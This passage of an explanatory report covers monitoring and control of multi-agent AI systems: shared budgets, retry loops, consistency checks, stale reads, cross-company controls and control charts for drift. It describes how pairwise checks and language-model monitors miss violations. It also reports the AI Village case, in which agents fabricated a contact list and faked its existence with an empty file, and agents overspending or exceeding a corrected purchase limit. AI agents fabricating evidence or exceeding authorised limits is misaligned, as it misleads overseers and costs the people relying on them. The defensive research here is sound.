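Correlated losses are harder to handle. The standard charge assumes that the company's recoveries vary independently, so that better results on some purchases usually offset bad results on others. But if fifty agents buy the same goods in response to the same alert and the price then falls, they will all try to cancel or resell at once. In Mohammadi's test of this case, the average recovery fell from 75% to 25%. A $10,000 purchase still used $5,200 of the budget, but the average loss rose to $7,500. The company exceeded its tolerance in 59% of runs, while the ledger showed that it was within budget.

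The ledger can raise its charges when it detects a burst, but it has to do so almost immediately. With a delay of five steps, the company still exceeded its tolerance in 39% of runs, and a delay of ten steps was no better than having no detector. This is because the simulated agents propose about 2.5 purchases per step during the burst, enough to fill an empty ledger in roughly twelve steps. Routine purchases will often have used part of the budget before the burst begins.

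Mohammadi analysed 38,452 recorded runs from the benchmarks τ-bench and AgentDojo to find out how common shared triggers are. Whether an agent paid, deleted or sent something depended mainly on the task and much less on which agent carried it out. The data support the claim that agents facing the same situation tend to act alike. They do not show how often a real company's agents face the same situation at the same time, so they do not establish Mohammadi's conclusion that actions are usually correlated.

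### Showing a team its budget

A company might try to avoid keeping a ledger by telling agents how much of the budget is left. Heng tested this on TeamBench, a benchmark in which a planner, an executor and a verifier work together. In the budget task, the team could run at most 20 commands in total. All the agents used gpt-6-sol.

| Arrangement | Runs over the limit | Commands run |
|---|---|---|
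| Ordinary team | 5 of 5 | 57–72 |
| Team sees the live count | 4 of 5 | median of 29 |
| Software refuses the 21st command | 0 of 5 | exactly 20 |
| Fixed quotas of 14 and 6 | 0 of 5 | at most 20 |

Ordinary teams ran a median of 70 commands, so the live count made a large difference. But it did not keep the teams within the limit, even though one of the agents was a verifier. Refusing further commands did keep them within it, and their average score for partial progress was 0.874, about the same as the 0.860 without a limit.

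These results come from five runs per arrangement, with one model and one task. Another model might respect the count more often, but two agents can still read the same count at the same moment and both use the last command, which is the race Khan reproduced.

Quotas prevent this race without a shared ledger. The executor could run 14 commands and the verifier 6, so neither had to check how many the other had run. This arrangement had the highest average score, 0.960, but the comparison is not quite fair because the runs with a shared limit also had to pass an additional sign-off check.

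Quotas can waste budget because one agent cannot use what another leaves over. In an extreme case from Khan's experiment, three agents each had a 20-unit share of a 60-unit budget, and none could make a call because each call required a reservation of 31 units. With a total of 100 units, each share was just large enough, and all three calls went ahead.

Heng's first attempt at the experiment failed because the software counted entries in an internal record that the task already limited, while the benchmark scored shell commands. The teams ran between 22 and 67 commands, and the limit made no difference. A purchasing office could easily make the same mistake if its ledger counted orders placed through the ordering system but not purchases on a company card.

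### Two agents that keep restarting each other

Some budgets limit attempts instead of money. *Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) studies teams of agents in which a later agent can send work back to an earlier one for repair. It shows how such a team can run forever even though each agent stays within its own limit.

Suppose one agent in the office drafts orders and another checks them. Each may return work to the other up to three times, but all of an agent's allowances reset whenever it receives returned work.

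| Event | Returns left for the drafter | Returns left for the checker |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 3 |
| The checker returns the order | 3 | 2 |
| The drafter returns it to the checker | 2 | 3 |
| The checker returns it again | 3 | 2 |

The last two events can repeat indefinitely, and neither agent ever has fewer than two returns left. Bhardwaj and colleagues blame the separate limits, but restoring the allowances matters just as much. If the allowances were never restored, the agents would have to stop after six returns.

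Their solution is a single counter for the whole team that nothing resets. If the team may start at most R rounds of repair, and agent v may make at most m(v) attempts per round, then

total attempts ≤ (R + 1) × the sum of m(v) over all agents.

The team makes one initial pass and at most R repair passes, and each pass can use at most the sum of the agents' attempt limits. If three agents have limits of 3, 2 and 5 attempts and R is 2, the run can use at most 3 × 10 = 30 attempts. If each attempt costs at most $0.50, the run costs at most $15. An operator can calculate both maximums before the run starts. The actual totals are usually lower because a repair may involve only some of the agents.

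The count also has to persist across restarts, because a count held only in memory goes back to zero if the program crashes. Bhardwaj and colleagues' software therefore reads the count from a saved log. When they removed this safeguard as a test, the program kept making repairs without end.

A loop can stay within its limit on attempts and still achieve nothing. While preparing the paper, the researchers had a loop that used all its attempts in every run because the agent returned empty output. They therefore also use a rule that stops a loop after several attempts without progress. In one test with a limit of ten attempts, this rule stopped a stalled worker after three.

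### What recorded overruns show

Khan collected 63 confirmed incidents in which agents used a language model more, or cost more, than their users intended. The incidents come from public fault reports on GitHub for 21 projects, from 2023 to 2026. One user reported the largest loss, about $2,150. Another spent $235 in four days on a repeating fault in Claude Code.

Khan analysed these incidents together with 47 related entries, such as requests for a missing budget feature. Of the 110 entries, 27 were mainly about retry loops, 22 about poor visibility of costs, 12 about the lack of any budget feature, and 11 about delegation to several agents. These counts are rough, because agreement was only moderate when a second person sorted the entries independently (0.44, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

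The catalogue is good evidence that overruns occur in many independently developed systems. It does not show how common they are, because Khan searched specifically for reports of excessive costs. Khan also observes that nobody prevented any of these overruns before a user had paid. This is not very surprising, since a prevented overrun would rarely lead to a fault report.

### Spending alerts and hard limits

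Many controls that people call budgets do not stop an agent from spending. An alert, for example, only informs someone. If an agent spends $3 a minute and nobody reads the alert for eight hours, the agent spends another $1,440.

A stricter control adds up the cost after each call and blocks the next call once the total reaches the limit B, but it still lets through the call that crosses the limit. If n agents make calls at the same time and each call costs at most c, their spending can approach B + n × c. Only a control that reserves each call's maximum cost before the call starts can keep the total within B.

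Khan compared these methods on a task that kept retrying, with a limit of two cents. Three popular agent frameworks, LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, limited the number of steps or turns. Two other tools added up costs after each call. All five exceeded the limit in 30 of 30 runs, while reserving the cost in advance never did. In a similar test with several models, spending under the limits on steps or turns reached as much as 1,395% of the budget. Such limits fix the number of calls but not the cost of each, the opposite of the cap on each order.

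The limits that model providers offer also differ in what they cover. According to Khan, Amazon's Bedrock service can withdraw access automatically when a session's spending crosses a threshold. However, it cannot divide the budget between agents within a session or count spending with other providers. OpenAI's "max_completion_tokens" setting limits only the length of a single answer. A company that uses both services has to track the combined total itself. It should also test each limit by using it up and checking that the next call fails.

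Reserving costs in advance requires a good estimate. Khan's default method reserved 6.2 times the actual cost on average, which can block calls that the budget could have covered. Estimates can also be too low when providers charge for hidden reasoning, because the limit on answer length may not include it. For a single agent, a counter written in four lines of code kept spending within the budget as reliably as Khan's full system.

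### A trading firm whose total did not stop its orders

Financial firms faced this problem long before companies used AI agents. On 1 August 2012, the automated trading system of the US brokerage Knight Capital malfunctioned. UNSW's *SEC charges Knight Capital with violations of market access rule* explains that certain orders triggered a known defect in the order-routing software, which could then no longer recognise when orders had been filled. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 2013) found that the firm's safeguards had failed to prevent millions of erroneous orders.

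A check on one order at a time can miss a repeated order, just as it can miss a repeated invoice payment. Knight also had a tool that monitored its overall risk. Quimbee's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* describes how the firm had not linked it to the system that entered orders, so orders did not stop automatically when they exceeded the firm's capital thresholds. The system kept sending orders while staff looked for the cause, and Knight lost $460 million.

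The regulations already required checks at both levels. According to Mondaq, the SEC's market access rule covers erroneous and duplicate orders as well as orders that exceed preset limits on a firm's total credit and capital. Knight agreed to pay $12 million in the first case the SEC brought under this rule. In *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, the law firm WilmerHale advises firms to also have controls that halt a system when it behaves abnormally, as a circuit breaker does.

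Knight's case is closer to one agent stuck in a retry loop than to fifty agents that each have a good reason to buy. Its orders were errors, so a check for duplicates might have stopped many of them even without a limit on the total. Mohammadi's simulation has no duplicates to find, and the excess buying is visible only in the total.

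## Outputs that pass separately and do not fit together

A ledger can protect a shared budget because the agents' spending adds up to one number. Other things that agents share have to match rather than add up. If one agent orders metric bolts and another orders inch nuts, the parts won't fit together, but each order can satisfy its agent's instructions and no total will reveal the problem.

### A wrong conversion among three agents

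Heng gives the example of three agents that work on the same steel beam. The design agent records the length in metres and passes it on in millimetres. The fabrication agent converts millimetres to inches, and the cost agent converts inches back to metres. An inch is 25.4 millimetres, but the fabrication agent divides by 25. For a beam of 1 metre, the agents calculate

1 m → 1,000 mm → 1,000 / 25 = 40 in → 40 × 0.0254 = 1.016 m.

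The correct length in inches is 39.37, so 40 looks plausible to anyone who reviews only that handover. The other two conversions are correct. The mistake becomes clear only when someone compares the last length given for the beam, 1.016 metres, with the first, 1 metre.

A gate with the right factor could also catch this mistake by repeating the calculation. Many handovers have no official factor, for instance when an agent matches item names in two catalogues, but comparing the start and end of a loop still works in those cases.

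The comparison needs a small tolerance, since even the correct 39.37 inches converts back to 0.999998 metres. It can also miss errors that cancel out. If the cost agent also assumes 25 millimetres to the inch, it converts 40 inches back to exactly 1 metre, but a workshop that cuts the beam to 40 real inches will make it 1.6% too long. Two agents that run on the same model could easily share such a mistake.

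### Why a loop is harder to check than a tree

A pairwise check compares two agents that exchange information. Whether such checks are enough depends on how the agents are linked. Suppose the purchasing office has two approved suppliers and uses separate agents to buy bolts, nuts and washers for one job. It sets three rules:

- Bolts and nuts must come from the same supplier.
- Nuts and washers must come from the same supplier.
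- Bolts and washers must come from different suppliers, so that the office does not depend on one company.

Each pair of agents can satisfy its own rule. The agents can also satisfy any two of the rules at once, but not all three, because the first two together require every item to be assigned to one supplier and the third forbids that.

Without the third rule, the links form a chain. The bolt agent picks a supplier, the nut agent follows it, and the washer agent follows the nut agent. The same procedure works for any tree, where only one path connects any two agents. Starting at one agent and moving outwards, each new agent has to agree with only one that has already chosen. In a loop, the last link joins two agents that have already chosen, and their choices may conflict.

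Heng takes the exact result from database theory. The result requires that every option one agent still considers open has a matching option at its neighbour. It also requires that if two agents share a fact, every agent on the path between them holds it too.

Pairwise checks miss the supplier conflict because they test only whether each pair of agents could still make compatible choices. Once all three agents have chosen, comparing their actual choices will show that at least one rule is broken, so the office should make this comparison before any order goes out. Checking larger groups of agents does not solve the problem in general, because a check of fixed size can always miss a conflict in a longer loop. In a ring of ten agents, for example, nine neighbouring pairs might have to use the same supplier and the tenth pair different ones. Any nine of these rules can be met together, but not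 all ten.

A company can also remove the loops by having every agent settle its choices with one coordinator. The links then form a star, which is a tree. The coordinator needs the shared facts themselves, because a summary could leave out one that matters.

For reversible conversions such as units, a monitor can check every loop with surprisingly few comparisons. It picks enough links to connect all the agents without forming a loop, carries a value along them, and then compares the values at the two ends of each remaining link. The number of comparisons for a connected group is

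links − agents + 1.

The three beam agents need one comparison. Ten agents that are all linked to each other have 45 links and need 45 − 10 + 1 = 36 comparisons, although the links form more than half a million loops.

Heng tested this on 600 simulated networks with one wrong link each. The method found every error and pairwise checks found none, as the mathematics implies. The results for the shortcuts are more informative. Checking only loops of up to six links found 66.2% of the errors, and checking randomly chosen loops found 94.5%. The same method works for the three supplier rules, because with only two suppliers each rule either keeps the choice or switches it. Going once around the loop switches it once, so the agents don't end at the supplier they started with. For more complicated rules, a full check can take far more computation, depending on how densely the agents are linked.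 A pipeline of a hundred agents can take less computation to check than five agents that all depend on each other.

### Different items that become the same

Matching names in a loop can produce errors, just as converting units can. Suppose the office's catalogue lists zinc-plated and hot-dip galvanised bolts separately because only the galvanised ones last outdoors. One agent matches the zinc-plated bolts with supplier A's "coated bolts". A second agent matches those with supplier B's "galvanised bolts", and a third matches these with the office's hot-dip galvanised bolts. Each match looks reasonable, but together they imply that the office's two kinds of bolt are the same item.

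Heng looked for such collisions in public results from the Ontology Alignment Evaluation Initiative, a yearly comparison of programs that match terms between ontologies. An ontology is a formal vocabulary that defines a field's concepts and how they relate. The programs matched seven ontologies about organising conferences, two at a time. Of 45 complete networks from 2018 to 2024, 23 contained a collision that no pairwise check could detect (95% confidence interval for the share, 37% to 65%). In a typical case from 2025, the matches made "author" and "author of paper" equivalent, although the second is a narrower term in the same ontology.

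A collision can signal a mistake but does not prove one. In the 2025 results, 41.7% of the matches involved in collisions were missing from the official reference answers, compared with 27.0% of the other matches. The difference suggests that collisions point to errors, but the reference answers are incomplete.

In another experiment, Heng gave language-model agents 40 matching tasks built from the same data, each with a hidden conflict. In some arrangements, a separate agent handled each pair of ontologies, and software merged the results. The F1 scores for the final matches run from 0 to 1 here.

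| Arrangement | Tasks with a collision left | Mean F1 |
|---|---|---|
| One agent with all the candidate matches | 0 of 40 | 0.803 |
| Separate agents, no check | 9 of 40 | 0.796 |
| Separate agents, pairwise check | 9 of 40 | 0.796 |
| Separate agents, network-level check | 0 of 40 | 0.774 |

The pairwise check never raised an alarm. The network-level check removed all nine collisions and raised no false alarms on 20 tasks without a conflict. The test covered only 40 tasks and one model, so the true rate of collisions for separate agents could be anywhere from 12% to 38%.

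F1 dropped because of how the collisions were repaired. The software reported each collision to every agent involved, and each agent deleted its own match. The agents deleted 47 matches to resolve nine collisions, although one well-chosen deletion per collision would have been enough. Finding the smallest repair can be very hard in a large network, even when finding the conflict is easy. An office could send each collision to one person or agent to decide, but Heng has not tested this. If the catalogues are small enough, giving them all to a single agent avoids the problem.

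### Shared words and shared mistakes

Agents can also use the same word for different things. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical power cut in which one agent manages the grid and another writes public announcements. The grid agent reports that a substation is "stable", meaning safe from collapse but too fragile for a full load. The other agent takes "stable" to mean "repaired" and tells residents to use power normally. They switch on their appliances, and the substation fails again.

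A message with fixed fields would help here if it included the maximum safe load as a number. But fixed fields are not always enough. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* that two companies can use the same field name, such as "deadline" or "authorised", and mean different things by it.

The opposite problem arises when all the outputs fit together but rest on the same mistake. In another hypothetical case from the 2025 report, a forecasting agent misreads 10.5K units on a chart as 105K. The agents for purchasing, production and shipping then all plan for 105,000 units, so a consistency check would find nothing wrong.

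A real example comes from the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share files and a group chat. According to the 2026 report, an agent running on OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts in mid-2025. Another agent, asked to look up the list, created an empty file with a matching name, and the others took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents searched for the list for four days, although people repeatedly told them it did not exist. Using models from different developers did not prevent the mistake. A record of who created the file, and from what source, might have exposed the mistake early.

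### Records that change while an agent works

Even a correct record can change after an agent reads it but before the agent acts on it. Suppose the cost agent gets a quote for a 1-metre beam from version 3 of the design. While it compares suppliers, the design agent lengthens the beam to 1.2 metres in version 4. The cost agent then orders the shorter beam. The supplier and price are acceptable, but the beam is too short because the agent relied on a stale read, meaning information that has changed since the agent read it.

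Database designers have a standard remedy, which works as follows for agents:

1. Each record has a version number that rises with every change.
2. The software notes the version of every record the agent reads.
3. When the agent proposes an action, the software checks that those versions are still current. If one has changed, the agent has to read the record again.
4. The software performs the check and the action as a single step, so no other agent can change a record in between.

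If every action follows this procedure, the result is the same as if the agents had taken turns. It is hard to know what to include in step 2. An agent may place an order because of a quote it read five steps earlier, even if the order does not mention the quote. Since the software cannot tell which records influenced the model, the safest choice is to include everything the agent read, but then a change to an irrelevant record will sometimes block a good order.

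The check also has to happen at the commit. In a small simulated pipeline, Heng changed a source after the plan was complete. A check at the planning stage missed the change in all eight cases, and a check at the commit caught it in all eight. Neither check can catch a delivery that nobody entered in the stock record, because the record keeps its old version number.

A version check also cannot protect an action that is already complete. If a supplier accepts an order and later cancels it, the agent may have finished its work and made its last call, so the check never runs again. A second monitor has to compare completed actions with the current records and alert the agent when an action is no longer in effect.

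Heng tested both monitors on the telecom part of τ²-bench, where the customer controls a phone and the agent controls the phone company's systems. Twelve tasks contained planted changes. The ordinary check in the table below tests an action against the current records but does not track what the agent read earlier.

| Planted change | Measure | No check | Ordinary check | Version check and monitor |
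|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fact changes after the agent reads it | Runs that relied on the old fact | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| A completed change is silently undone | Average score | 0.00 | 0.07 | 1.00 |
| An action comes to break a current rule | Runs with a violation | 14 of 34 | 0 of 35 | 0 of 34 |

The version check explains the first row, and the monitor of completed changes explains the second. In each of the 15 runs, the monitor sent one notice and the agent then redid the change. The third row shows that an ordinary gate is enough when the problem is visible in the current records.

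These samples are small, since the 15 runs repeat only three tasks and the ten runs with a stale read repeat only two. All the runs used the same model, and Heng planted the changes, so the results don't measure how often such failures occur in practice. They do show that the two monitors can work when the failures happen. The purchasing office could get a similar benefit from a simple program that compares its open orders with its suppliers' lists every night.

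### Correct answers that hide a broken rule

In the stale-read test, all ten runs that used the ordinary check received full marks on the benchmark, even though each had relied on an outdated fact. An office that judges its agents only by their results would have found nothing to correct.

Han (2026) studied this problem directly in *Where Do Multi-Agent Systems Fail?* In one example, a team of agents has to choose between two answers, BETA and DELTA. Two independent reports support BETA, each with a weight of 2. Two reports support DELTA, each with a weight of 3, but both are copies of the same news story, and copies count only once under the rules, so BETA should win 4 to 3. In one run, the step that admits reports counted both copies, which put DELTA ahead 6 to 4. The team still answered BETA, because the agent that combined the reports also had the rule in its instructions and applied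 it. The public transcript looked just like one from a run in which the admission step had worked.

To be certain that a rule was broken, Han replayed each run up to the relevant step, then continued it three ways: unchanged, with the rule broken, and with the rule restored. When the rule for admitting reports was broken, 43 of 72 runs still gave the correct answer. Most of the others ran out of tokens, and with a larger allowance the number of correct runs rose to 58.

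Breaking a rule in any of three other places made every run fail. In these runs, a required message never arrived, the shared records lost a fact, or the system rejected the final action. The agents had no other way to reach the right answer in the benchmark. A run can therefore break a rule and still produce a correct result only if another part of the system can make up for the violation. Han's tasks show that this can happen, but not how often it happens in companies.

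The purchasing office might require two independent quotes for each large order. An agent could break this rule by accepting quotes from two websites that belong to the same dealer. If the price happens to be good, the order looks fine, but the same mistake may be expensive next time.

To find such violations, a monitor needs the team's internal records, such as which reports each agent received and how the admission step counted them. Han asked a language model to identify the broken rule in 288 runs. The model was right in 26% of the runs when it had only the public outputs and in 63% when it also had the internal records. Even with those records, it missed most of the violations in the admission step.

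The model was also overconfident. When Han removed the records needed to settle the question, the model still gave a definite verdict in 576 of 768 cases. A prompt that stated what counts as a violation, what evidence proves one, and when to answer "unknown" reduced this to 53 of 533. With this prompt, however, the model gave no valid answer in about a fifth of the cases, so the comparison is not quite fair.

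The improvement did not carry over fully to other software. With the better prompt, removing irrelevant records did not change the verdict in any of the 287 pairs of cases from the benchmark. In a system built by other developers, the verdict stayed the same in only 13 of 28 pairs. A company should test such a monitor on its own records before relying on it.

### When the other agent belongs to another company

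A company can collect internal records only from its own agents. If a supplier also uses an agent, the supplier keeps that agent's logs and monitoring, and neither side can follow the whole exchange. The company may not even know it is dealing with an agent, because the supplier can replace a salesperson with one without any change to the company's systems.

Mistakes are also harder to reverse across companies. The 2026 report describes a buyer who gives a purchasing agent a $20,000 limit, then corrects it to $10,000 during a negotiation that lasts several days. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new one. The buyer's own software could have caught this stale read by checking the limit again just before the agent committed to the deal. After the deal, the buyer has to go through the marketplace's dispute process.

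Reid and colleagues sort possible controls by who can put them in place. The office can put some in place by itself, while others need an agreement among the companies or a marketplace that sets rules for all of them.

| Problem | What the office can do alone | What needs other companies |
|---|---|---|
| A word means different things to two agents | Use fixed fields for its own handovers | Agree on what terms such as "delivery" mean |
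| An agent makes a deal that nobody authorised | Have a person approve large purchases | Have both agents confirm the terms, and allow time to cancel |
| Nobody can trace a failure to its source | Log its own agents' actions | Share agent identities and a log that reveals tampering |
| A harmful pattern spans several companies | Monitor its own agents | Report incidents and combine data in a shared monitor |
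| Nobody can test the whole system | Test against simulated suppliers | Hold joint tests in a shared environment |

The shared monitor matters most when every purchase is reasonable by itself. Suppose a seller cuts its price slightly and many buying agents switch to it. The seller responds by raising its price, the agents all move to the next-cheapest seller, and the cycle repeats. No buyer can detect this from its own orders, but a marketplace could see it in the combined orders and slow or pause trading.

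Companies may not want to share the data that such a monitor needs, but they might agree to share patterns. In a 2025 trial by Swift, the international payments network, thirteen banks improved their fraud detection by sharing patterns instead of customer data. For some loops, the office may not need anyone's records, because it could send a known length or item number through its partners' systems and check whether the same value comes back.

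Each company can sign the part of a shared log that covers its agents, which prevents it from changing that part unnoticed later. But the signature does not prove that the entries were true.

Reid and colleagues present these controls as options and do not test how well they work together. Deals between two companies' agents are still rare, so there is little experience to draw on. Walmart, for example, uses agents to negotiate with suppliers, but people still negotiate for the suppliers. On the open internet, an agent may also deal with others that have not accepted any common rules. The office then has only its own controls, so it should strictly limit what its agent can buy or agree to there.

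## Slow changes and patterns across many runs

Some failures cannot be detected from any single run, even by a monitor that has the whole trace and every other agent's records. An agent may pay slightly more for bolts each month or file every galvanised bolt under the wrong category. A supervisor may approve requests in autumn that it would have blocked in spring. To detect such failures, the office has to compare many runs with each other or with an outside standard.

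### Three types of anomaly

Chandola, Banerjee and Kumar (2009), in *Anomaly Detection*, a survey of the field, define anomalies as patterns that do not fit a well-defined notion of normal behaviour. They distinguish three types:

- A **point anomaly** is a single item that stands out from all the other data, such as a card payment far above what the cardholder usually spends.
- A **contextual anomaly** stands out only in its context. If someone spends $100 in most weeks and $1,000 in Christmas week, a $1,000 week in July is anomalous.
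- A **collective anomaly** is a group of related items that is unusual as a group, although each item may be normal. In a recording of a heartbeat, a low value is normal, but the same low value for too long is a sign of an irregular beat.

In the purchasing office, a $4,900 order for pencils would be a point anomaly, and an order for road salt in July would be a contextual anomaly. Both could pass the gate. A bolt price slightly above average for ten weeks in a row would be a collective anomaly.

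Chandola and colleagues note that most research deals with point anomalies. Their survey leaves out methods for collective anomalies, which they consider too different to cover with the rest. They also note that adding context can turn one type of problem into another. For example, the office could track the difference between the price it pays and the market price that week, so that a general rise in the price of steel would not look like a change in the agent.

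### Fixed limits and cumulative sums

Factories have long had to detect small, lasting changes in a series of measurements. NIST's *Process or Product Monitoring and Control*, a handbook chapter from the US standards agency, traces the control chart to a memorandum that Walter Shewhart wrote at Bell Telephone Laboratories in May 1924. The chart converts each new value x into

z = (x − μ) / σ,

where μ is the average during a normal period, called the baseline, and σ is the standard deviation, a measure of the usual spread. The chart raises an alarm if z is above 3 or below −3. If the values follow a normal distribution, this happens by chance with probability 0.0027, or about once in 370 observations.

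Suppose the true average rises by one standard deviation. The upper limit is now only 2σ above the average, and the lower limit is 4σ below it. The chance of an alarm at each observation is

p = P(Z > 2) + P(Z < −4) = 0.02275 + 0.00003 ≈ 0.0228,

where Z follows the standard normal distribution. Let T be the average number of observations until an alarm. The office always needs at least one, and with probability 1 − p the wait starts again. Therefore

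T = 1 + (1 − p)T, so T = 1/p ≈ 44.

With one price a week, the office would overpay for about ten months before the chart raised an alarm. The chart is slow because it tests each value separately, as a per-action check does.

A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, remembers earlier values. It starts at S(0) = 0 and calculates

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + z(t) − k),

with an alarm when S(t) exceeds h. Common settings are k = 0.5 and h = 5. As long as the average stays at the baseline, each step lowers the sum by 0.5 on average, and the sum stays near zero. After a shift of one standard deviation, each step adds 0.5 on average, so the sum needs about ten steps to reach 5. NIST's more exact figure is 10.4.

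The value of k depends on the shift that the office wants to detect. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, recommends half of that shift, which gives the fastest detection among charts with the same average time between false alarms. The reason lies in how strongly one observation favours a shift of δ over no shift. For normally distributed values, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio is

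δz − δ²/2 = δ(z − δ/2).

With k = δ/2, the chart therefore adds up the evidence for a shift and resets to zero whenever the total turns negative.

NIST compares the average number of observations before an alarm:

| Shift in the average | Fixed limit at 3σ | Cumulative sum, k = 0.5, h = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None (false alarm) | 371 | 930 |
| 0.25σ | 281 | 140 |
| 1σ | 44 | 10.4 |
| 2σ | 6.3 | 4.0 |
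| 3σ | 2.0 | 2.6 |

The fixed limit in this table detects changes in both directions, while the figure of 930 is for a sum that detects only increases. An office that also wants to detect decreases needs a second sum, and the two together give a false alarm about every 465 observations, which is still less often than with the fixed limit.

A fixed limit detects large, sudden changes faster than a cumulative sum does. In NIST's worked example, the measurements jump by more than 5σ at the 13th sample. The cumulative sum raises its alarm at the 14th, but a limit at 3σ would have done so at the 13th. An office can easily run both charts on the same data.

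### Thirteen weeks of bolt prices

Suppose the office's agent buys 400 boxes of bolts every week. In the baseline period, the average price is $12.00 a box, with a standard deviation of $0.20. In week 5, the agent starts choosing offers with faster delivery, which cost about 20 cents more per box.

| Week | Price per box | z | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $12.10 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| 2 | $11.80 | −1.0 | 0.0 |
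| 3 | $12.16 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 4 | $11.94 | −0.3 | 0.0 |
| 5 | $12.30 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 6 | $12.12 | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| 7 | $12.36 | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| 8 | $12.14 | 0.7 | 2.6 |
| 9 | $12.24 | 1.2 | 3.3 |
| 10 | $12.06 | 0.3 | 3.1 |
| 11 | $12.38 | 1.9 | 4.5 |
| 12 | $12.18 | 0.9 | 4.9 |
| 13 | $12.26 | 1.3 | 5.7 (alarm) |

No price comes near the fixed limit of $12.60, and the most expensive order costs only $4,952, so the gate allows every order. The cumulative sum passes 5 in week 13, at the ninth order after the change. It was last at zero in week 4, which suggests that the change began in week 5, so the office can look for a cause in its traces from that week.

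The same method works for a supervisor's approvals. If the supervisor reviews n requests a week and approves a share p of them, the standard deviation of the weekly share is √(p(1 − p)/n). For a supervisor that approves 80% of 400 requests, this is 2 percentage points. A rise to 82% is a shift of one standard deviation, which a cumulative sum would detect in about ten weeks and a fixed limit in about a year.

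The approval rate can rise because the supervisor has become more lenient or because the agents have started to make better requests. To separate the two explanations, the office could give the supervisor the same set of old requests every week. Any lasting change in those verdicts must come from the supervisor.

### Moving baselines and repeated observations

These calculations assume that the office knows the baseline and that the observations are independent. Data from agents often break both assumptions.

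An office can only estimate its baseline. With 16 weeks of prices, the estimated average is typically off by about σ/√16 = 0.25σ. If the estimate is too low by that much, normal prices appear on the chart as a shift of 0.25σ. According to NIST's table, a false alarm then comes about every 140 observations instead of every 930.

Like ProbGuard's estimates, a baseline can go out of date when the office changes the agent's model or prompt. But continually recalculating it from recent data can hide drift. If prices rise 1% a week and the office compares each price only with the previous week's, the difference stays between about 0.6σ and 1σ for a year, far below the fixed limit. The same rise crosses the limit in week 5 if prices are compared with the original baseline. A person should therefore approve each new baseline.

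Observations are not independent if an agent reuses its own earlier work. By chance, about one quote in 18 is at least 1.6σ above average. If the agent uses such a quote for five orders and the office counts each order as an observation, the sum rises by at least 5 × 1.1 = 5.5 and triggers an alarm. The office has only one observation, so it should count quotes instead of orders.

The normal distribution can also fit poorly. NIST advises against setting limits at three standard deviations for highly skewed data. The cost of a run is often skewed because a few runs take far longer than the rest.

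An overall average can also hide a serious change in a small category. Suppose custom parts make up 5% of orders, and their error rate rises from 2% to 20% while the rate for all other orders stays at 2%. The overall error rate rises only from 2% to 2.9%. A separate chart for custom parts would show the change clearly, but each added chart produces false alarms of its own.

### Errors that were always there

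A control chart cannot detect an error that was already present in the baseline. If the agent has filed galvanised bolts under "office supplies" since its first day, nothing changes and the chart signals no problem. In NIST's terms, a process that is "in control" is predictable, but its average may still be unacceptable. Methods that look for unusual items fail for a related reason. According to Chandola and colleagues, those that need no training data assume that normal items are far more common than anomalies. Such methods would treat the misfiled bolts as normal, because that is how the agent usually files them.

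Someone has to check a sample of records against the correct categories. If the agent misfiles all the items of one kind, and they make up 4% of records, a random sample of 50 has about an 87% chance (1 − 0.96⁵⁰) of including at least one. Checking one record for each kind of item in the catalogue is more efficient, because the agent always makes the same mistake and a single record is enough to reveal it.

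### Monitoring 220 audit runs

*Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (Boston, Hanson and colleagues, 2026) compares monitoring within runs and across runs on the same early-stage agent system for auditing. The system was meant to find bills that a company had failed to record and important events after the end of the accounting period.

The researchers generated documents for 120 fictional cases, with ten documents in each, such as invoices, purchase orders and bank statements. Twenty cases had only a clean version. The other 100 had both a clean version and a version with one planted error, such as a wrong total or a quantity that differed between two documents. This made 220 runs. The errors covered five types at four levels of difficulty.

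The system had two known defects. It read every document as if it were an invoice, and the component that should have compared documents never received the other documents. The system therefore reported no errors in any run. The monitors checked the system's logs after each run, using rules and statistics, not a language model.

Monitors within a run checked each document or compared it with the others in that run. Monitors across runs compared a run's average with those of all the other runs, so that an extreme value could not shift its own baseline. A structural monitor checked whether the system had processed every document on its list.

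| Scope | What the monitor measured | Findings | Source of the findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within runs | Whether extracted fields match the document | 10,057 | Every document read as an invoice |
| Within runs | Two other statistical measures | 79 | Not explained |
| Across runs | Completeness of the extracted data | 23 | Attributed to varying effects of the defects |
| Across runs | Concentration of time in one stage | 74 | Attributed to varying effects of the defects |
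| Structure | Listed documents that the system did not process | 220 | A fault in the test simulator |

The number of findings per run, 10,453 in total, varied much more for some monitors than for others. The monitor that exposed the invoice defect produced about 46 findings in every run, while the cross-run monitors produced findings in only 41% of runs. Boston and colleagues measure this variation with the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean), which was 0.02 for the invoice monitor and 1.25 for the cross-run monitors. A nearly constant count suggests a fixed defect, while a varying count suggests a problem that depends on circumstances. An operator can make this distinction without knowing the correct answer to any task.

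The structural result is much weaker than it appears in the abstract. The integration gap that the monitor found with perfect consistency was a real mismatch, but it came from the simulator rather than the agent system. According to a footnote, the simulator had counted hidden macOS files as documents, so the list showed twenty documents instead of ten.

One of the timing monitors raised no alarms, and probably never could have. It looked for values more than three standard deviations from the average of the same run. Among ten values, none can be more than 9/√10 ≈ 2.85 standard deviations from their average, because an extreme value also shifts the average and increases the spread. An office that checks small batches can avoid this problem by taking its baseline from earlier runs.

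The runs with planted errors looked the same as their clean versions, although Boston and colleagues had expected the monitors' findings to vary more in them. They conclude that the system's defects masked the errors. This is plausible, since a system that reads a delivery note as an invoice is unlikely to detect a wrong quantity on it, but they did not repair the defects and repeat the test. The main monitors measured extraction, timing and missing documents, not whether amounts agreed, so they might have missed the planted errors in a working system too. An office should plant a few errors of its own and check that its monitors flag them before it treats a lack of alarms as good news.

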